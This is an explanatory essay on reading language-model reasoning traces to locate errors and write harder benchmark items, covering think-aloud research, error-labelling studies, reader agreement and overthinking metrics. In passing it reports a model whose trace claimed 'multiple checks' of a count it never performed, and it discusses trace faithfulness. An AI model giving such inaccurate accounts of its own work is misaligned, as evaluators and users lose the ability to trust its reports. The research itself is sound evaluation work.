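# Reading a model's chain of thought to find where it struggles and to design harder tests

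## What a reasoning trace is, and how it might guide the writing of test questions

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write extended intermediate text before it gives a final answer. This text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Some test developers read these traces to see where a model goes wrong on a question, then use what they find to write harder questions. Educational testing has a similar, older practice, in which developers listen to people solve draft questions aloud. People have long disagreed about how much such talk is worth, and the same disagreement applies to reasoning traces.

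### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from the text before it. A model that answers immediately works only from the question, while a reasoning model first writes out steps and then computes its answer from both the question and those steps. Developers usually train models to do this by rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer. Users can turn reasoning off in some models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, lists Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B as able to run with or without a chain of thought on the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). OLMo 3.1 has a separate set of weights for each mode.

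Traces can be very long. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) collected traces from three models on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, with 32 attempts at each problem. One model averaged 13,025 tokens per trace. At about 85 tokens per step, a reader would have to read about 150 steps for one attempt at one problem.

The prose in a trace is informal, with plans, calculations, checks and fresh starts in whatever order the model produced them. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gives examples from a task in which models had to count the items in a list. One model stopped its running tally at 93 and then wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was the correct number. Another, given 37 items, wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count" and answered 36, but its trace contained no counting.

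Evaluators cannot always read a model's raw trace, the unedited text of its reasoning. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can save the raw trace, but some companies withhold it for their closed models and return a summarised trace, a shorter version that the provider has rewritten. A summary may omit the repetitions and false starts that interest a test designer, and its length is a poor guide to the length of the original. Some responses contain evidence of reasoning but none of its text. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning after being told not to, separates readable reasoning fields from non-text signals in its test protocol.

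A model writes an elicited trace in its visible output when the prompt asks it to explain itself or show its steps. *StressEval* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) obtained its traces by prompting GPT-5.2 for chain-of-thought answers. Evaluators can get elicited traces from almost any model, but the prompt's wording affects them, and a reasoning model may also have written a hidden trace.

Opinions differ on what a reader can learn from a reasoning trace. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, counts chain-of-thought methods among the popular ways of interpreting AI systems, or explaining what they are doing in terms a person can understand. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the visible text carries useful information about how a model organises its reasoning, whatever the text's exact relation to the computation behind the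 answer. On that view, a reader can study a trace as a record of behaviour.

### Items, pass rates and the limits of a score

An item is one test question together with its reference answer and scoring rule. In an invented example, the question is how many ways six people can sit down to dinner if Ann and Ben refuse to sit next to each other. The item's last sentence adds that the table is round and that seatings that differ only by rotation count as one. The reference answer is 72, because six people can sit round a table in 5! = 120 ways, and Ann and Ben are neighbours in 2 × 4! = 48 of these. A solver who overlooks the last sentence and treats the seats as a row gets 6! − 2 × 5! = 480. The scoring rule gives one mark for 72 and nothing for any other number.

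A model's answers usually vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators repeat the question. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the model gets right, so 8 correct answers in 32 attempts make 25%. The pass rate depends on the model and on the harness, which is the software and settings around the model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory and limits. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* classifies 697 incorrect traces. Some ran until they used up the token budget. In others, the model computed a number that never reached the visible answer because it stayed in the reasoning channel or got lost in formatting.

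A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Once the leading models answer nearly all of the questions correctly, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Evaluators then call it saturated, and someone has to write harder questions.

A score alone gives a question writer little to work with. A pass rate of 25% on the dinner item shows that the model often fails it, but not why. The model may have overlooked that the table is round, forgotten about rotations, miscalculated 4! or run out of tokens. The wrong answers help a little, since repeated answers of 480 would suggest that the model treated the seats as a row. But they often vary, and different errors can produce the same number. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) criticizes benchmarks in general, including broad collections such as MMLU and BIG-bench, for measuring what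 models produce rather than how they produce it.

*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) lists several things that "failed" can mean: an unlucky sample, a single bad step, a local wrong turn, or an approach that is wrong throughout. A question writer would want to treat these differently, and an unlucky sample is no basis for a new question. The logic problems in *The Tell-Tale Trace* produce two kinds of failure that both score zero. The model must decide whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true. When such an assignment exists, failing traces gradually narrow into repetitive checking. When none exists, the failing model has picked the wrong procedure altogether.

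Researchers already read failed traces to learn what overall accuracy does not show. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark on systems whose state changes step by step, sampled up to three failures for every combination of model configuration, difficulty level, task and answer type, taking the shortest, median and longest traces when there were more than three. The sample contained 2,960 failures from 36 model configurations. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent then reviewed the diagnoses of individual cases and proposed fine-grained failure modes, and the final scheme has five major ones. The number of errors about transition semantics, the rules by which one state becomes the next, stayed comparatively stable when the models reasoned with more effort, while errors in searching through possible behaviours, inferring properties and putting the solution together became fewer. These counts come from a capped sample,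 so they are not failure rates, but an item writer who wants questions that stay hard when models reason with more effort could start with transition semantics.

Reading traces by hand is difficult, though. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked people how they diagnose traces. Some examined the opening plan, others looked at key assumptions or results, and some watched for repetition as a sign of difficulty. Many found the traces too long and badly organised to hold in mind, and several lost track of the reasoning where the text corrected itself or branched.

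### Thinking aloud, and the objection to it

Developers of tests for people face the same shortage of information, and one of their remedies is the think-aloud session. A person says what they are thinking while solving a draft item, and the developer records it. If several people say they are seating the guests in a row, the developer knows that the last sentence of the dinner item is easy to miss. If they make a multiplication mistake instead, the wording doesn't need to change.

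In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave a theory of thinking aloud. Psychologists of the time often dismissed think-aloud reports as a form of introspection, which they had discredited. Ericsson and Simon proposed to treat the reports as data, like response times and eye movements, rather than as direct observations of thought, and to model how people produce them. In their model, a person thinking aloud puts into words what they are attending to in short-term memory. At Level 1, the content is already verbal and the person just speaks it. At Level 2, they must first translate an image or other non-verbal content into words. Level 3 reports require filtering or inference, as when an experimenter asks for motives. Speaking should change the person's thinking only if the instructions ask for information they would not otherwise have attended to.

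They also separated concurrent reports, which people give while they attend to the information, from retrospective ones, which they give later and often have to piece together. They wanted reports to fit other evidence too. If a subject merely agrees that they used subgoals, that is very little evidence, because they could agree without consulting any memory of the solution. A report is much harder to dismiss when the subject immediately names specific subgoals that are relevant to the problem and consistent with the rest of the record.

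Professional guidance on testing recognises evidence of this kind. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. According to Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, the 1999 edition was the first to treat response processes explicitly as a source of validity evidence. Such evidence shows how well what examinees do when they respond matches what the test is meant to measure. For instance, a test of mathematical reasoning should make people reason about the material rather than run through a memorised algorithm. *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a slide on the website of the US National Assessment Governing Board, lists think-aloud protocols and "cognitive labs" under this heading.

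But such studies are rare. Padilla and Benítez cite a review in which only 1.8% of papers on test validity examined participants' response processes, and their own search of the literature since 1999 found 63 papers. Researchers who collect what participants say code it against outside criteria instead of accepting it as a transparent record of thought. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) applies the same rule to language models. A Q-matrix is a table of the skills each test item requires. The method prompts a model for steps labelled with the skills they use, then checks those steps against external criteria.

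Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raised the standing objection in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and that when asked what influenced them, they name whatever seems a plausible cause. Part of their evidence is an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. Most people could not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Maier then walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and the person typically started on the pendulum within 45 seconds. When asked how the idea came, people said that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a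 third mentioned the hint. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had shown to be no help. They all credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people's reports are sometimes right, chiefly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, but they attributed this to a lucky guess based on a general theory.

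Ericsson and Simon replied that people gave inaccurate reports when asked about information they had never attended to, because they had to infer an answer instead of remembering one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates the distinction, saying that people may be able to report information involved in their thinking without having access to the process responsible for it. On this account, Maier's subjects could have reliably reported that they were tying a weight to the cord, but not where the idea had come from. The first kind of report is enough to show a developer that a solver has put the dinner guests in a row. To write another item that causes the same mistake, the developer also needs to know why it happened, and the objection still applies to reports of that kind.

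A raw trace is most like a concurrent report, and an explanation that a model gives after its answer is most like a retrospective one. The parallel is loose, because Ericsson and Simon's defence of concurrent reports depends on a theory of human short-term memory, and we would need separate evidence to show that anything similar holds for a language model.

### From a trace to a new item: six premises

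Evaluators have begun to read traces. Epoch AI, a research institute, has studied traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, and the ARC Prize Foundation has analysed replays of models' attempts at its puzzles. The next step is to use traces to write new items. Suppose an evaluator sees in the failed traces on the dinner item that the model wrote down 6! early on and never went back to account for the round table. The evaluator makes a diagnosis, a stated claim about which step failed and which feature of the item caused the failure. Here the diagnosis would be that the model fixed its counting rule too soon because the decisive condition came last. The evaluator then writes an item on another subject in which a late condition again changes the count, and expects models to find it hard.

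That expectation depends on six premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. A reader can find the step at which the work went wrong. In the dinner trace this is the line with 6!, and a second careful reader would pick the same line.
2. Length, persistence and reversal in a trace indicate difficulty. If the model spends thousands of tokens on the seating rule, keeps to the row through several checks or changes course late, then the seating rule is what gave it trouble.
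3. The visible text reflects what produced the answer. Researchers call this property faithfulness. The model reached 480 by counting seats in a row, as it wrote, and not by a route that left no mark in the text.
4. The trouble comes from the model and not from the item or the setup. The dinner item has one defensible reading and a correct reference answer, and the harness allowed enough tokens to finish.
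5. A new item can reproduce the cause. A late condition in a question about, say, railway timetables sets off the same premature choice of rule.
6. The new item is harder for that reason, and for more than one model. The pass rate drops because of the late condition and not because the arithmetic got longer, and it drops for models whose traces the writer never read.

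## Finding the step where the reasoning went wrong

The first premise holds only if careful readers agree on where a trace went wrong. How often they agree depends partly on how they interpret "the step where it went wrong", which can mean at least three things.

### Three steps that readers confuse

The first wrong statement is the earliest false claim in a trace, whether or not the model corrects it later. The first unrepaired error is the earliest wrong step that the model does not correct and that the answer depends on. An influential step is one whose removal or regeneration changes how often the model reaches its answer, and it may be true. These are three different steps in this invented trace on the dinner item, which ends in the wrong answer 480.

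1. Number the chairs 1 to 6.
2. Six people can fill six chairs in 6! = 620 ways.
3. Wait, 6! is 720.
4. The pairs of neighbouring chairs are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6, so there are five.
5. Ann and Ben can take a pair in 2 ways and the others can sit in 4! = 24 ways, so they are neighbours in 5 × 2 × 24 = 240 seatings.
6. That leaves 720 − 240 = 480.

The first wrong statement is the 620 in step 2, which step 3 corrects. The first uncorrected error is in step 4, which doesn't treat chairs 6 and 1 as neighbours even though the table is round.

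Step 1, which numbers the chairs, contains no mistake. A solver who starts this way and counts all six pairs of neighbouring chairs gets 720 − 288 = 432 seatings, and dividing by 6 to treat rotations as the same seating gives the correct answer, 72. But suppose an evaluator keeps step 1 and has the model continue from there 100 times, and it answers 480 in 85 of those runs. When the evaluator deletes step 1 as well, the model answers 480 in only 30 of 100 runs, because it often seats Ann first and arranges the others relative to her, which accounts for the rotations. Keeping everything up to step 4 raises the figure only from 85 to 90. By this measure, numbering the chairs contributed far more to the wrong answer than the false statement about neighbours did.

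Blaming a different step would lead to a different new test item. A writer who blames step 2 would ask for larger factorials. One who blames step 4 would look for other problems in which the last element of a sequence is next to the first, and one who blames step 1 would look for problems in which the obvious notation hides a symmetry. Studies of traces also differ in which of these steps they record, so their counts are hard to compare.

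### Asking experts to read

*Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) describes what fourteen mathematicians thought of 29 traces from o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. The problems came from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI supplied the raw traces, which it usually withholds. Thirteen of the 29 ended in a correct answer.

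The mathematicians found the model extremely knowledgeable. On about 66% of the traces, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant mathematical results. They also found hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas, in about 75% of the traces. That is about 22 traces, but only 16 had wrong answers, so at least about six reached a correct answer despite a hallucination. A reader who took the first wrong statement in one of those six as the cause of a wrong answer would be mistaken, because the answer was correct.

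Some correct answers came from a guess. In one case the model made a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing", and it occurred in a substantial minority of the correct traces. It is possible on FrontierMath because only the final number or expression is scored.

About 18% of the wrong answers were very close to being right. In one problem on partition theory, the problem's author wrote that the answer would have been correct if the model had just added up a series of outputs. The mistake was a missing step, so a reader can't point to a line where the reasoning went wrong. Other failures can't be traced to a particular step either. One mathematician complained that the model had a few favourite ideas and made no real progress once it had used them up.

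The study has several limits. OpenAI ran the test itself, on a subset of FrontierMath and with its own software. Epoch AI received only some of the traces and did not receive the code. Ho and colleagues did not check whether the traces were faithful. They report ratings and comments on whole traces, so we can't tell whether two of the mathematicians would have marked the same step.

### Labelling what each sentence does

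Another method labels each sentence by the kind of work it does, regardless of whether it is correct. The labels come from Alan Schoenfeld's research in the 1980s, which used hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud while working on unfamiliar math problems. Schoenfeld divided their work into episodes such as planning and checking. The examples below are invented for the dinner item.

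| Label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Repeats the question | "Ann and Ben refuse to sit next to each other." |
| Analyze | Recalls a theory, works out a relationship or introduces symbols | "Call the chairs 1 to 6." |
| Plan | Announces the next step | "Next I'll subtract the seatings where they are neighbours." |
| Implement | Carries out a plan | "720 − 240 = 480." |
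| Explore | Tries out an idea or makes a guess | "Maybe four people would be easier to start with." |
| Verify | Judges whether something is correct | "Yes, 2 × 24 is 48." |
| Monitor | Hesitates or comments on progress | "But wait." |

In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to answers that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights, gave to questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Trained annotators labelled 38 answers by hand, two for each of 19 mathematical skills, or 3,087 sentences in all. They labelled each paragraph before its sentences, because a model can plan or calculate in the middle of a long check, and a sentence alone may not show that a check is under way.

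The team then tested whether a model could do the labeling. With a bare prompt, GPT-4.1 gave the same label as the annotators to 59.5% of the sentences. Adding the annotators' guidebook and some worked examples raised this to 68.1%, and to 80.5% on the smaller test set the team used to compare methods. GPT-4.1's most common mistake was labeling analysis as verification, which would mislead anyone who treats verification as a sign of trouble.

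*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added an eighth label, Answer, and scaled the method up to 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 labelled the sentences. Its labels matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 7,067 sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

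To find which patterns accompany wrong answers, the team used 500 labeled traces from five models to fit a statistical model that predicts from the labels whether an answer is correct. Traces were more likely to end correctly if exploration led into monitoring or fresh analysis. They were less likely to end correctly if exploration took up a large share of the text or led straight to verifying or answering. The predictors did not include problem difficulty, though, and a hard problem could cause both the long exploration and the wrong answer.

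The labels suggest where to start looking for an error, such as the end of an exploratory passage, but they can't identify the error itself. Step 4 of the dinner trace counts as analysis, and it still would if it listed all six pairs of chairs.

### Handing the reading to a model

People read long traces slowly, and the larger studies use models to read them. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation gave coding agents replays of puzzle attempts, and *StressEval* uses a model to analyse failures.

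In *PetriBench*, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed each of the 2,960 failed traces separately. The problems concern Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. The agent had the question, the model's response, the net, and a solver that can compute the net's exact behavior. The researchers asked it only to describe the earliest concrete point where the reasoning failed. They gave it no list of error types, because a list written in advance might reflect what people expect or happen to notice.

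Afterwards, an agent proposed categories without knowing which model or task each description came from, and a person merged its proposals into the final five. A new agent then sorted all 2,960 cases again from scratch, and could leave a case unsorted if there was too little evidence. One category covers traces in which the reasoning supports the right answer but the model reports a different one, so a reader who looked only for bad reasoning would miss the error.

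As one check on the results, the researchers point to a category called property inference, which covers invalid conclusions about a system's long-run or overall behavior. Two of the six tasks don't require such conclusions, and the agent put none of their failures in that category. This is some evidence that the agent applied the categories sensibly, but it doesn't show that the agent found the right step. Nobody checked all the labels by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under test, so it diagnosed some of its own failures.

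*Reasoning Jury* uses several models. Software splits the trace into numbered steps, and each model independently lists the defects it finds, giving the step numbers, a description, a severity rating and a supporting quotation for each. The models then debate their lists under a moderator that sees the discussion but not the problem or the trace. In a version that uses less computation, one model reads everything and merges the lists.

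The main test used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to competition problems in which people have labelled every step. The score combines the share of faulty steps a reader catches with the share of sound steps it leaves alone, and 100 is perfect. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, scored 82.3 after debating. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 83.9. These solutions average only about nine steps. On DeltaBench, a collection of long reasoning traces in several subjects, the three copies scored 61.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 58.4. The two collections differ in more than length, but the material an item writer works with looks more like DeltaBench.

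The researchers also used a jury of four models to profile errors on the 2026 AIME. The list of error types came from traces by gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The error counts came from a different model, Nemotron-3-Super, which attempted each of the 30 problems 64 times. The jury flagged 8,711 of the 295,453 steps in these 1,920 traces, or about 3%, and rated 3,681 of those flagged steps fatal.

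The jury flagged at least one defect above the lowest severity in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers and in 505 of the 1,536 traces with correct answers. Some of the flags in the second group may be false alarms, and others may mark real errors that the model corrected or that did not affect the answer. A flagged step is therefore a weak basis for a new test item until someone has checked that the answer depended on it.

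An item writer also needs to know what went wrong at the step, but the benchmark scores measure only whether the jury found the right location. The researchers tested the descriptions of the errors indirectly by having Nemotron-3-Super make a new attempt for each of the 877 flagged traces. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps the jury had flagged, and 76.2% when it also received the descriptions and severity ratings. The descriptions evidently helped, though a description can help by giving away part of the solution even if it misjudges the original mistake.

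In *ReasoningLens*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws a long trace as a tree, with broad strategies at the top and calculations folded inside them, and then searches it for errors. They tested it on 130 traces, first screening out traces that already had errors and then using GPT-5.4 to insert errors of known types. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro reading the traces, the tool scored 82.3 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its flags that were right. It found 88.3% of overthinking cases but only 48.2% of logical errors, such as contradictions and conclusions that don't follow. With Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the five models tested, it found 25.9% of logical errors. These are probably the errors an item writer would most like to find.

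The system in *When the Chain Breaks* checks individual sentences by looking up factual claims on the web and translating the rest into formal logic, where a solver tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The researchers tried it on 13 DeltaBench traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, in which a team of ten had labelled the errors, including those the trace later corrects. The system caught 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5, with a simple yes-or-no prompt, caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. The designers accepted the false alarms because a person can dismiss a few wrong flags faster than they can search a whole trace. The solver also flags any small leap or unstated assumption, and both are common in ordinary mathematical writing.

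Sixteen people used the system and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. None of them used plain text instead, so the ratings do not show how they would have managed without the tool. One participant, a mathematics student, used it on a 97-step trace of a digit-by-digit calculation. She followed the links back from the wrong answer to a step where the model mentioned borrowing one from the thousands but left the thousands digit unchanged. Other flagged steps were slips that the model later tried to fix. Another participant said it still took a "fair amount of reasoning" to work out why an error had happened.

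### How far readers agree

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) directly measured agreement between readers. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark covering many subjects. The prompt asked for numbered steps, so the 237 traces were written on request and are much tidier than raw reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues studied the models' own errors instead of inserting errors, as the *ReasoningLens* test did, because inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes models really make.

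In a pilot study, six annotators read the same 18 traces. In the main study, physicists read 174 of the 237 traces, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately labelled all 237 through a structured debate. The table gives the agreement between pairs of annotators in the pilot and between the physicists and the models in the main study.

| Question | Pairs of annotators | Physicists and models |
|---|---|---|
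| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| Which step, give or take one? | 64.3% | not reported |

The 51.4% agreement rate covers only the traces in which both sides named a step, and random choices would have matched 15.1% of the time. Readers agree fairly well that something is wrong, but they agree on where it is only about half the time, even in solutions that typically have 10 to 13 steps. The pilot also asked for the type of error. Two categories accounted for 74.5% of the answers, and the main study dropped the question.

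Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement. Suppose a model tries to solve a problem using conservation of energy, gets nowhere and moves on. One reader may call that a wrong turn, and another may call it ordinary problem-solving. Yeadon and colleagues do not count trying and dropping an approach as an error, but they do count a false claim made along the way, even if the model later corrects it or nothing depends on it. They record the first false step and do not judge which step was most responsible for the answer, because they consider that a second, less reliable judgement. Under their rule, the dinner trace goes wrong at step 2.

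The rule is easier to apply, but it often picks out harmless steps. Twenty-four traces reached the correct answer despite an error in the reasoning. Eight of these errors were either in an exploratory branch or explicitly repaired by the model. Seven were in side claims that the question did not require, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that left the answer unchanged. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. One of these was on a question about whether a violin mute raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the mute lowers the amplitude, which is a different quantity, and got the right answer by luck because the mute also lowers the frequency. The other 83 traces with errors had wrong answers, and in those the first false step may matter more often.

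Models that read a chain of thought also disagree about which steps are wrong. *Reasoning Jury* tried keeping only the steps that a majority of the models had flagged. Those flags were right 86 to 93% of the time, but they covered only 38 to 63% of the faulty steps, because the models rarely flagged exactly the same steps.

Knowing the reference answer also changes what a reader finds. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for the first false step in each trace. On average, the models identified that step in 26% of the faulty traces without the reference answer and 38% with it. With the answer, they missed fewer faulty traces but placed more of their flags after the first error, as a reader might when working backwards from the wrong result.

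The researchers then gave seven of the models false reference answers. When the false answer matched the wrong answer a trace had reached, the share of these faulty traces that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When the models read a sound trace alongside a wrong reference answer, the share they flagged rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags were on a step in the middle of the reasoning. An error in the answer key can therefore lead a reader to pinpoint a mistake that isn't there. The models did best when they had to commit to a judgment before seeing the true answer and could then revise it, which raised the share of errors they located correctly to 42%. An evaluator could easily ask human readers to work in the same order.

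Readers probably find it even harder to agree on where the reasoning went wrong in raw traces, because these contain branches and corrections. Four of the nine people surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* lost track of the reasoning at such points. Some of the nine also checked steps against web searches or their own knowledge, so two readers may disagree simply because one knows the subject better.

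### Regenerating a step and counting the answers

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar, Nanda and Conmy, 2025) describes a way to find the influential step without asking anyone to judge it. They cut the trace off just before a sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times, then do the same with the sentence left in place. If the two sets of answers differ a great deal, the sentence matters. From the first set, they count only continuations that replace the sentence with one of a different meaning, since a model that rewords it has not taken another path. The sentences that mattered most tended to be those that set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier one.

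This gives evaluators a count in place of the judgement that Yeadon and colleagues wanted to avoid. It can also help with the dispute over exploratory branches. If an evaluator deletes a branch containing a false claim, lets the model continue, and gets the same answers as before, they have good reason to treat the claim as harmless on that item.

However, the method takes a lot of compute. A trace of 150 steps would need 15,000 continuations, although an evaluator could avoid most of them by testing only the few steps that readers have flagged. The method also requires a model that can resume from the middle of its own raw trace, which usually means one with public weights. It can also miss a step that matters. If a trace makes the same false claim twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, because the model can still rely on the other.

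Regeneration does not show why a step had its effect. In the dinner trace, the model may number the chairs because the word "round" appears only in the last sentence, or because it usually numbers things in counting problems. To tell which, the evaluator would have to move the sentence about the round table to the beginning and see whether the model still numbers the chairs.

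## Wasted effort: thinking too long, switching too soon, and repeating

The second premise is that length, persistence and reversal in a trace are signs of difficulty. Length is the easiest to measure because software can count tokens. But a long trace can mean that the item takes many steps, that the model keeps checking an answer it already has, or that it drops one idea after another, and an item writer would learn something different from each.

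### Overthinking, underthinking and looping

Overthinking means continuing to generate tokens after reaching a correct answer. Underthinking means dropping a promising line of thought before working it out. A model is looping when it repeats the same sentences or steps without adding anything, sometimes until it runs out of tokens. All three can make a trace longer, so underthinking, despite its name, often occurs in very long traces.

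Useful checking can look much the same. Suppose a model reaches 72 on the dinner item and then tries its method on four people, where it can list the two allowed seatings by hand. The check doesn't change the answer, but it could have exposed a mistake, whereas writing "so the answer is 72" five more times could not. The model has no reference answer to show that the check is unnecessary. Only a reader who has the answer can call the extra tokens overthinking, and the value of habitual checking depends on how often it corrects an initial wrong answer.

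Repetition isn't always wasteful, since redoing a calculation can catch a slip. Sampling temperature controls how much a model's word choice varies, and setting it very low can make reasoning models repeat themselves. An evaluator who sees a loop should therefore try another temperature before concluding that the question caused it.

### Two measures of wasted tokens

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, proposed an early measure of overthinking called outcome efficiency. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, two of the first reasoning models with readable traces. When they asked QwQ for 2 plus 3, it solved the problem 13 times, with detours through binary and Roman numerals, and used 901 tokens. The first solution took 39. For N test items, the formula is

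outcome efficiency = (1/N) × Σ σᵢ × (T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the response to item i, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. The factor σᵢ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer anywhere and 0 otherwise. The 2 + 3 response scores 39/901, or 4.3%. If a model writes a correct trace of 3,000 tokens on the dinner item and first reaches 72 at token 900, the score is 900/3,000, or 30%.

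The average is harder to interpret because a response with no correct answer counts as 0. If the model also writes one such response, its average efficiency over the two falls to 15%, although it hasn't done any more rechecking. A low average can therefore mean that the model rechecks too much or that it fails to find correct answers. And because σᵢ only records whether a correct answer appears, a trace that reaches 72 at token 900 and then changes its answer to 480 would also score 30%.

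Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, proposed a matching score for underthinking. They divide a trace into thoughts, stretches of reasoning separated by changes of approach, and consider only responses with wrong answers:

underthinking score = (1/N) × Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

N is now the number of wrong responses, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct thought. Suppose a model writes 8,000 tokens on the dinner item. By token 1,600 it has proposed seating Ann first and arranging the others relative to her. This would work, but the model drops the idea and gives the wrong answer, 480. The response scores 1 − 1,600/8,000 = 0.8. If a trace contains no correct thought, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the score is 0, because the model didn't abandon a correct idea.

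A score of 0.8 doesn't show how the model used the other 6,400 tokens. It may have tried twenty ideas for a few hundred tokens each, or spent all of them on a single row of chairs. Trying many ideas would suggest that the item offers many tempting approaches, while staying on one would suggest that it has one very tempting approach.

Both measures also depend on information that a reader may not have. Outcome efficiency requires the reference answer and a way to find where the trace first reaches it. Chen and colleagues had a language model split each response into separate solutions. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) instead made the model answer after every step and recorded when it first got the answer right. In correct traces from three open-weight models, the first right answer came within the first 33% of the steps on average. A forced answer can be a lucky guess,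 though, so the model may still have had work to do then.

The underthinking score depends on judging whether an unfinished idea would have led to the right answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output) as judges. Both were given the problem, the thought and the correct answer, and a thought counted as correct if either judge reported full confidence that it could lead to that answer. Tested on 35 correct and 55 incorrect thoughts, this method classified about 82% of each group correctly. A judge that has been given the answer may complete a vague idea itself and then credit the original trace for it.

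### How much of the extra text is waste?

Most of the extra solutions Chen and colleagues saw made no difference to the score. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of cases. That first solution typically took up less than 60% of the tokens. The second solution often repeated the first one's method as a check, and the third more often tried something new. To measure repetition, Chen and colleagues also calculated process efficiency, the share of tokens in solutions that use a new method. The 2 + 3 response has seven distinct methods among its 13 solutions and a process efficiency of 35.8%.

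The text a model writes after reaching the correct answer is sometimes useful. Belkhiter and colleagues found that once a model has reached the correct answer, its trace shifts from restating the problem and recalling definitions to verifying and concluding. They built a system that detects this shift and stops the model. On standard benchmarks, it saved 20 to 50% of the tokens at similar accuracy. On harder problems, it had to let the model continue for longer to avoid losing accuracy, which suggests that the later steps contribute more there.

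*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on easy and hard questions. The easy part has 1,327 general questions in 72 domains, such as how many centimeters long a 1-meter steel rod is, and 133 simple math problems. Llama-4-Maverick, which answers without a reasoning trace, wrote the general questions and an answer to each. The researchers kept a question only if the model gave a matching answer in all eight later attempts. The hard part has 550 logic, graph and similar problems and 60 competition math problems. The researchers selected tasks on which a small model with reasoning turned on beat a much larger one without reasoning by more than 10 percentage points.

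On the easy part, a correct answer earns less credit the more reasoning tokens the model uses, from full credit with none to 0.7 with 300 and zero with 1,000 or more. A model's overall score is the harmonic mean of its score on the easy part and its accuracy on the hard part, so it has to do well on both to score highly. OpenAI's o3 came first with 71.1%, followed by gpt-oss-120b, the best open-weight model, with 68.3%. Three models that can run with or without reasoning show the trade-off between the two parts most clearly.

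| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy on easy questions | Reasoning tokens per easy question | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 95.9% | 0 | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 98.1% | 1,588 | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | off | 96.9% | 0 | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | on | 98.3% | 1,632 | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 97.4% | 0 | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 99.3% | 706 | 58.3% |

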